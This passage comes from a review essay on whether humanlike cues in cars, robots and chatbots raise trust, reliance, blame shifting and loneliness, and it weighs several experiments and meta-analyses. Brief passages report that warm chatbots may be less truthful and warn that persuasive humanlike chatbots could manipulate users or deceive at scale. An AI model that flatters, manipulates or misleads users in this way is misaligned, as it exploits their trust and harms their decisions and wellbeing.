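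This should not be counted as a failed replication, because the studies differed in several ways. Wallbridge and colleagues mostly tested the effect of giving a voice a body, and Iris had no body. Their participants watched a video instead of sitting in a simulator, and their car had initiated an overtaking manoeuvre, whereas Iris was just driving along. Still, someone else was officially at fault in both crashes, and Iris received less blame while the robot did not reliably do so.

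Adding more humanlike features can also reduce trust. *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* (2025) reports an experiment with 84 people in which a car's voice agent called drivers by name, expressed emotions, did both or did neither. Drivers were more likely to see the car as having a mind capable of experience when it did both. But they showed less behavioral trust than when it only expressed emotions, and they found it less useful than when it did either one alone. With only about 21 people per version, the exact pattern may not replicate.

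The best summary of the vehicle research is a meta-analysis, *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?*, which combines 70 effect sizes from 66 articles and 5,903 participants. On average, humanlike interfaces barely raised trust (by 0.04 standard deviations). Voices and other sounds raised it by 0.30, but visual features such as faces lowered it by 0.48. Whether the features were superficial or deep made no significant difference, and older participants seemed to benefit more than younger ones.

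Iris had a voice but no face, so the relevant comparison is with 0.30, not 0.04. The 2014 figure for overall trust, 0.48, is higher, but a study with about 33 people per group is too small to distinguish it from 0.30. The experiment may well have found a real effect of voice, but it is a poor basis for a claim about humanlike cars in general.

In a position paper, *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) points out that the talking assistant in a car is usually a separate system from the one that drives. If a passenger asks why the car braked, the assistant may be guessing, as another passenger would, while speaking as though it were the car. Iris's recorded lines were also unrelated to how well the simulated car drove. Hardin cites one attempt to make the separation obvious by giving the driving and entertainment systems different agents, but this made no significant difference to trust.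 So a voice, the cue that seems to raise trust most dependably, may give passengers very little information about the driving.

### Robots and other machines

The usual benchmark for robots is a 2021 meta-analysis of 78 studies by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch. They found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but how much it helped depended heavily on circumstances such as the robot's intended work. They found no reliable gain in task performance, so people may trust a humanlike robot more without getting more done with it.

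A newer review by Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, combined 62 studies of 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and humanlike appearance, movement, personality and voice. This agrees with the robot benchmark but seems hard to reconcile with the near-zero average for cars. One possible explanation is that a face suits a robot that greets people but seems odd on a dashboard. The averages differ so much that it makes sense to consider the particular machine and cue before quoting any of them.

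The results may also depend on the kind of study. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers five studies of anthropomorphism. Four were experiments, and their results were mixed, with several null or dependent on some further condition. The fifth surveyed people who already used a virtual assistant, and those who saw it as more humanlike also thought it had more integrity. Such a survey can't show whether seeing an assistant as humanlike makes people trust it, or whether people come to like an assistant that has worked well for them and then start to see it as humanlike. Five studies are few, but the contrast is a reason to give more weight to experiments that change how humanlike the machine is.

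In an even larger meta-analysis, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer (2026) used 1,191 effect sizes to compare customers' views of automated agents and human staff. Customers still tend to react worse to the machines. That explains why companies want humanlike machines, but it doesn't show whether making a machine more humanlike closes the gap.

### Saying one trusts a chatbot and taking its advice

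Colombatto and colleagues studied reliance directly, using a language model instead of a car. They asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. These ratings fell into two groups, intelligence (such as memory, planning and reasoning) and experience (such as happiness, fear and guilt), which closely match agency and experience from the earlier research.

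When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their answers, people switched 58 percent of the time. They switched more often if they saw more intelligence in ChatGPT, and slightly less often if they saw more experience in it. People who rated it as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (r = .25), but they were no more likely to take it (r = −.10), and the statistical evidence against a positive link was strong.

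Stated trust is still informative, since participants who said they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the quiz did take more of it (r = .58). But people who see consciousness in a chatbot speak well of it, and whatever causes this apparently doesn't affect their choices. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making agents humanlike raised stated trust more than trusting behavior. Carter and colleagues likewise conclude from the literature that any effect usually appears in what people say and not in what they do. The Iris experiment found the opposite pattern, with a clear effect on heart rate and startle but no significant effect on stated trust. This is another reason to doubt that calmness in a crash measures reliance.

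More reliance isn't always better. In the quiz, the advice was right about 62 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers, so switching left their accuracy unchanged. People who happened to get better advice didn't accept significantly more of it. They had little way to tell it was better, since the task wasn't designed to teach them how good the advice was.

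These results support the 2014 finding more than its explanation. Waytz and colleagues measured anthropomorphism mostly with items about intelligence, and in the quiz, too, people who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT relied on it more. But Waytz and colleagues defined a humanlike mind as one that can both think and feel, and people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT relied on it slightly less. A voice might therefore increase trust in a car if it makes the car seem alert, but not if it makes the car seem nervous.

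Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs but didn't change them, so their results can't show that seeing intelligence in a chatbot *causes* people to take its advice. Someone who has found ChatGPT useful for years may call it intelligent for that reason. Colombatto and colleagues also suggest that apparent feelings could matter more for advice about a relationship or mental health than for a question about the population of Colombia. Participants also faced no penalty for a wrong answer, whereas someone who lets a car drive risks a crash.

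## Whether humanlike design helps or harms users

In his early advice to designers, Waytz saw distrust as the problem and humanlike cues as part of the solution. In their 2014 paper, he, Heafner and Epley suggested that blurring the line between human and machine could make people more willing to use technology in place of humans. In a Slate article that May, he described the Iris experiment and slightly overstated its effect on self-reported trust.

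In *How to Make Robots Seem Less Creepy*, Waytz and Norton (2014) recommended that designers give robots faces, voices, mimicry, empathy and some unpredictability, especially for emotional jobs such as preschool teaching. They suggested a round head and wide eyes for a robot therapist. To illustrate empathy, they cited a study of online travel and dating services, in which users were slightly happier waiting 30 seconds while seeing messages about how hard the service was working than getting their results at once. Critics of humanlike design are bothered by this kind of effect because nothing in the account suggests that the results were any better.

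Waytz and Norton's strangest recommendation concerns unpredictability. They based it on a five-month study in which toddlers got on best with a robotic classroom assistant when its behavior varied. That result fits the effectance prediction, but the toddlers presumably weren't relying on the robot for advice. A patient deciding whether to follow a robot's medical advice needs to know when the robot is likely to be wrong, and erratic behavior makes that harder to judge.

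Jaffe (2014), in *The Psychology Of Anthropomorphic Robots*, quotes Waytz as telling designers that "simple cues will work", though Waytz also said that a self-driving car should be intelligent first and foremost. Around 2018, in the slides *Humans and Machines*, Waytz still listed humanlike design as a remedy for distrust, along with explaining how an algorithm works and letting users adjust it. His stated goal was to maximize trust, which people who study calibrated trust would call the wrong goal because users should have very little trust in a bad machine.

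His 2019 book *The Power of Human* is about a different danger, that faceless technology is leaving people with too little human contact. In the podcast *How You Should Divvy Up Work Between People and Machines* that year, he recommended leaving moral decisions to people and giving machines the dull work and some of the emotional labor. In *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans* (2023), Cerf and Waytz argued that people should compare AI's risks with those of human decision-makers, not with perfection. They didn't discuss humanlike design, but Waytz disclosed in his author note that he had consulted with Google on its chatbot, Bard. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 handbook chapter he wrote with Gray, Yam and others, adds that people are least sure what to make of machines that are more humanlike than a simple device but not quite humanlike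 enough to pass for a person.

Waytz has therefore shifted his emphasis from how a machine should look to which jobs it should do. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn the 2014 advice, or to have said much publicly about people trusting a humanlike machine too much.

### The overtrust argument

Critics worry most that users will trust humanlike machines too much. They argue that humanlike cues lead users to see a mind in a machine, which leads them to trust it. Users can't judge a machine's reliability from these cues, so their trust can rise while its performance stays the same.

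Some cues lead people to see machines as more humanlike. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use what looked like a language model. People who heard its answers as well as reading them anthropomorphized the system more, and rated its information as more accurate, than people who only read them. When the system called itself "I" instead of "the system", its answers seemed more accurate and less risky, but only in one context.

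Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same two cues on 1,530 American adults from four generations. Speech again raised both anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy, and "I" again had no general effect. The pronoun by itself doesn't appear to affect trust much, which is a problem for critics who single it out. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes the MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception". Turkle may still be right, since a deception can be wrong even if it changes little.

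The link between attributing a mind to a machine and trusting it is weaker. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without AI expertise to watch no video or one of three short videos. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, but had the same narrator and otherwise gave the same information. All participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

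People who saw the companion video attributed more mind to language models than any other group. The machine and tool videos affected trust in the models' answers but not beliefs about their minds. A cue could therefore also affect trust without anthropomorphism. A clear voice, for example, might raise trust just by sounding professional. Similarly, in the ChatGPT quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people relied more on the chatbot if they attributed intelligence to it, but not if they attributed feelings to it.

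Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran the broadest test, two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). Participants held open-ended conversations with a chatbot. More humanlike design increased anthropomorphism but did not consistently increase engagement or trusting behavior. Some design choices raised stated trust in Brazil but lowered it in Japan. When judging how humanlike the chatbot was, participants thought less about consciousness than about whether the conversation flowed and whether the chatbot understood their point of view. A questionnaire about free will and feelings could miss much of what shapes these judgments.

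Critics are mostly right that users can't judge a system's reliability from its humanlike cues. A synthetic voice reads out a wrong dose as smoothly as a correct one. Such cues could even go with lower reliability, since Neuroscience News reported in April 2026 on research suggesting that warm chatbots are less truthful. But designers can make a cue informative, as Carter and colleagues did with a voice that rose on wrong answers.

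Whether extra trust harms anyone depends on who is better at the task. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a user and a chatbot disagree. Let q be the chance that the chatbot is right in such cases, and suppose that a friendly voice raises the user's chance of switching by Δ, whether or not the chatbot is right. The user's chance of ending up with the correct answer changes by

Δ(2q − 1)

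If Δ is 0.1 and q is 0.7, the voice adds four correct answers per hundred disagreements. If q is 0.4, it reduces correct answers by two. An uninformative cue can therefore help people who would otherwise ignore a good adviser, the situation Waytz had in mind, but hurt people whose adviser is worse than they are. This is a problem for a general-purpose chatbot because it uses the same voice for every question, even though q varies from one question to the next.

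Overtrust may correct itself if users notice mistakes. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, suggest that friendliness makes trust fall more steeply after an error. This would protect users when the error is obvious, as when a robot drops a plate, but users who can't tell that a chatbot's answer is wrong have to check it. In the 2026 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, baby boomers were more likely to check answers about medication and health disorders, while Gen Z participants were more likely to check answers about cooking. Gen Z also anthropomorphized and trusted the system least, so the least trusting group was not the most likely to check answers about health, where mistakes are most dangerous.

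### Manipulation, confession and blame

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list 21 concerns in five overlapping groups: epistemic (such as overtrust), affective (such as emotional dependence), human agency, normative, and societal and institutional. Their article is a conceptual review, so the length of the list is little evidence of how common or serious each harm is. The ethics review by Ferrario and colleagues has the same limit. They found mostly discussions of risk, and little empirical work connecting the effects of humanlike cues to specific advice for designers or regulators.

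Critics worry about manipulation because companies can profit from it. Ferrario and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to use humanlike cues to keep people engaged, while users and institutions bear much of the harm. A chatbot that seems to care about a user could nudge her toward a purchase. In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025), Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West argue that language models are already very good at writing persuasively and at inferring people's traits from their writing. They warn that these abilities, together with conversation that people can't distinguish from a human's, would make deception possible on a huge scale. The danger they describe comes from what the systems can do, so it would remain even if every user knew the chatbot had no feelings.

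People tell chatbots private things. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* studies chatbot users through diaries, interviews and focus groups, and participants often hadn't mentioned these conversations to anyone before telling the researchers. But such research can't show whether humanlike cues lead people to confide. Some may confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person and won't gossip.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people attribute surprisingly high moral agency to some AI systems and warns that design choices can affect these judgments. If people blame a chatbot, they may overlook the company that built it. In the Iris experiment, the reduced blame extended to the car's engineer and manufacturer, which would be harder to justify if their software had caused the crash.

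Humanlike machines might also change how people treat one another. In his Slate article, Waytz responded to the fear that they encourage dehumanization. He said technology was equally likely to reveal new ways of seeing humanity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Kim and McGill that supports the fear. People who had watched a robot dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched a robot move objects. Watching a short video is very different from living with such machines for years, but Waytz offered no experiment to support his own view.

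### The case for humanlike machines

The simplest benefit of humanlike design is that users already know how to hold a conversation. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of users who find formal interfaces intimidating, and they cite a review of consumer research that found mainly positive effects from humanlike chatbots, including more trust and empathy. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text chatbots, in which Klein found that humanlike cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, such as attitudes, rapport and trust. The effect varied with the type of cue and the task. Higher trust is considered a benefit in this literature but a risk in the ethics literature, so researchers can agree on the data and still disagree about whether the effect is good for users.

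The effects are also mixed in education. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* that seeing a mind in a chatbot can help students stay motivated and learn, but also make it harder for them to notice its errors.

Waytz's case for humanlike design is strongest when the machine is safer than a person. Cerf and Waytz cite estimates that human error causes 98 percent of American traffic accidents and that self-driving cars could cut accidents by 76 percent. If these estimates are even roughly right, a driver who is too uneasy to use a good self-driving system is taking a real risk, and a reassuring voice might save her life. But the argument depends on the car actually being safer, and there is little evidence that humanlike cues lead people to adopt safer technology. The car experiments measured trust, calmness and blame over a few minutes,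 not what people bought or used.

Others defend chatbots' apparent empathy. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) reports that in tests based on classic psychology experiments, ChatGPT, unlike people, did not avoid expressing empathy for strangers or grow reluctant to do so over time. This defense concerns how available empathy is. Some participants in the Data & Society project would rather have a close friend or see a mental health professional but don't feel they can get either, so without a chatbot they may have no one to turn to.

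### Chatbots and loneliness

Guingrich and Graziano tested whether a humanlike chatbot could relieve loneliness, which would be a strong reason to build one. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their social health or relationships overall.

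Within the chatbot group, people who wanted company more at the start anthropomorphized Replika more, and those who anthropomorphized it more reported a greater impact on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that chatbots affect human relationships through anthropomorphism and call this a possible cause for concern. But their main measure of impact didn't distinguish harm from benefit. Participants rated the effect on their relationships from harmful to helpful on a seven-point scale, and the researchers used the distance from the midpoint, so answers of 1 and 7 got the same score and a large impact could be a good one. The researchers also measured anthropomorphism without manipulating it, so people who became absorbed in the chats for some other reason could have both attributed more mind to Replika and reported more impact.

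A much larger field experiment in 2026 found harm. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that economists asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the control group, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

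These two results are compatible. With about 91 people per group, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.41, so Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed a small harm. The French experiment could detect a difference of about d = 0.05, so its result is better evidence that a harm exists than that the harm is large.

Two other studies found similar results. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes research by Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk, who surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year and linked increases in chatbot use to greater loneliness. Osmonbekov also mentions an experiment in which texting daily with a chatbot designed as an ideal friend didn't make first-year college students less lonely, but texting a randomly chosen fellow student did.

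On the other side, nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot program reported less loneliness after using a chatbot. The pilot had no comparison group, so they might have improved without it, although a chatbot may also displace less human company for older people who live alone. An earlier trial of ChatGPT is also hard to interpret because it had no group without ChatGPT. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that use may have eased loneliness, but that people who chatted longer depended on it more and socialized less.

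Epley, who first proposed that lonely people look for minds in gadgets, told Osmonbekov that chatbot conversations don't give people the sense that another person knows them, because "there's nothing there". That fits the theory that anthropomorphism is a substitute for company, perhaps a poor one. The French experiment doesn't test this theory, because it compared chatbots with ordinary life, not humanlike chatbots with plain ones. Removing the name and the warm tone might prevent the harm, or might make no difference if the harm comes only from the hours spent typing.

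According to Pereira (2025), in *A.I. is about to solve loneliness. That's a problem*, the psychologist Paul Bloom accepts that AI companions can help some people but worries that relieving loneliness would weaken something essential in human life. On this view, loneliness is like a toothache, unpleasant but useful if it sends someone to the dentist.

### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to remove humanlike cues, and the two experiments by Cohn and colleagues suggest starting with the voice rather than the word "I". But removing speech would make a system harder to use for people who can't easily read a screen.

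A second approach is to tell people what they are dealing with. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that this won't work because, for most of human history, only living bodies could hold a conversation. Fluent replies therefore seem like evidence of a living speaker, even to people who know they are talking to a machine. Macrine wants designers to change the interface instead of educating users. Data & Society's participants fit this description, since they say their feelings are real even though they know the chatbot isn't. Madeline Reinecke likewise doubts that a notice saying a chatbot can make mistakes is enough.

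But the study by Chen and colleagues gives some support to education. Nine months after their first experiment, they showed the videos to 604 new participants and had them use a language model's answers to look up facts. Those who watched the machine video, which explained how a language model generates text, were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. That is closer to calibrated trust than a general drop in reliance would be. The video did not reduce how much mind people attributed to language models, so Macrine may be right that explanations can't remove the impression of a mind, but may be wrong to conclude that they are useless.

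Small changes in wording look less promising. Project Liberty's *What happens when we anthropomorphize AI?* relays a suggestion that writers say an AI system "recommends" or "classifies" instead of "decides". Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that used either humanlike or computational metaphors and found no effect on their attributions of mind to language models. A five-minute video may influence people more than a few verbs in a news story.

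Peter, Riemer and West think that telling people not to anthropomorphize AI systems will fail as the systems become more convincing. They call for combined action on design, deployment and regulation, and leave open how far designers should pursue humanlike abilities. Their proposal is a sensible research agenda, but no one has tested whether it would work.

The remaining option is to keep the cues but make them match the machine's ability, as Carter and colleagues' rising voice did. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which expressions of uncertainty reduced reliance. But Carter and colleagues had the right answers in advance, which a chatbot doesn't have. If a chatbot said "I'm not sure" as often about true answers as about false ones, people would rely on it less but would be no better at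 choosing when to rely on it.
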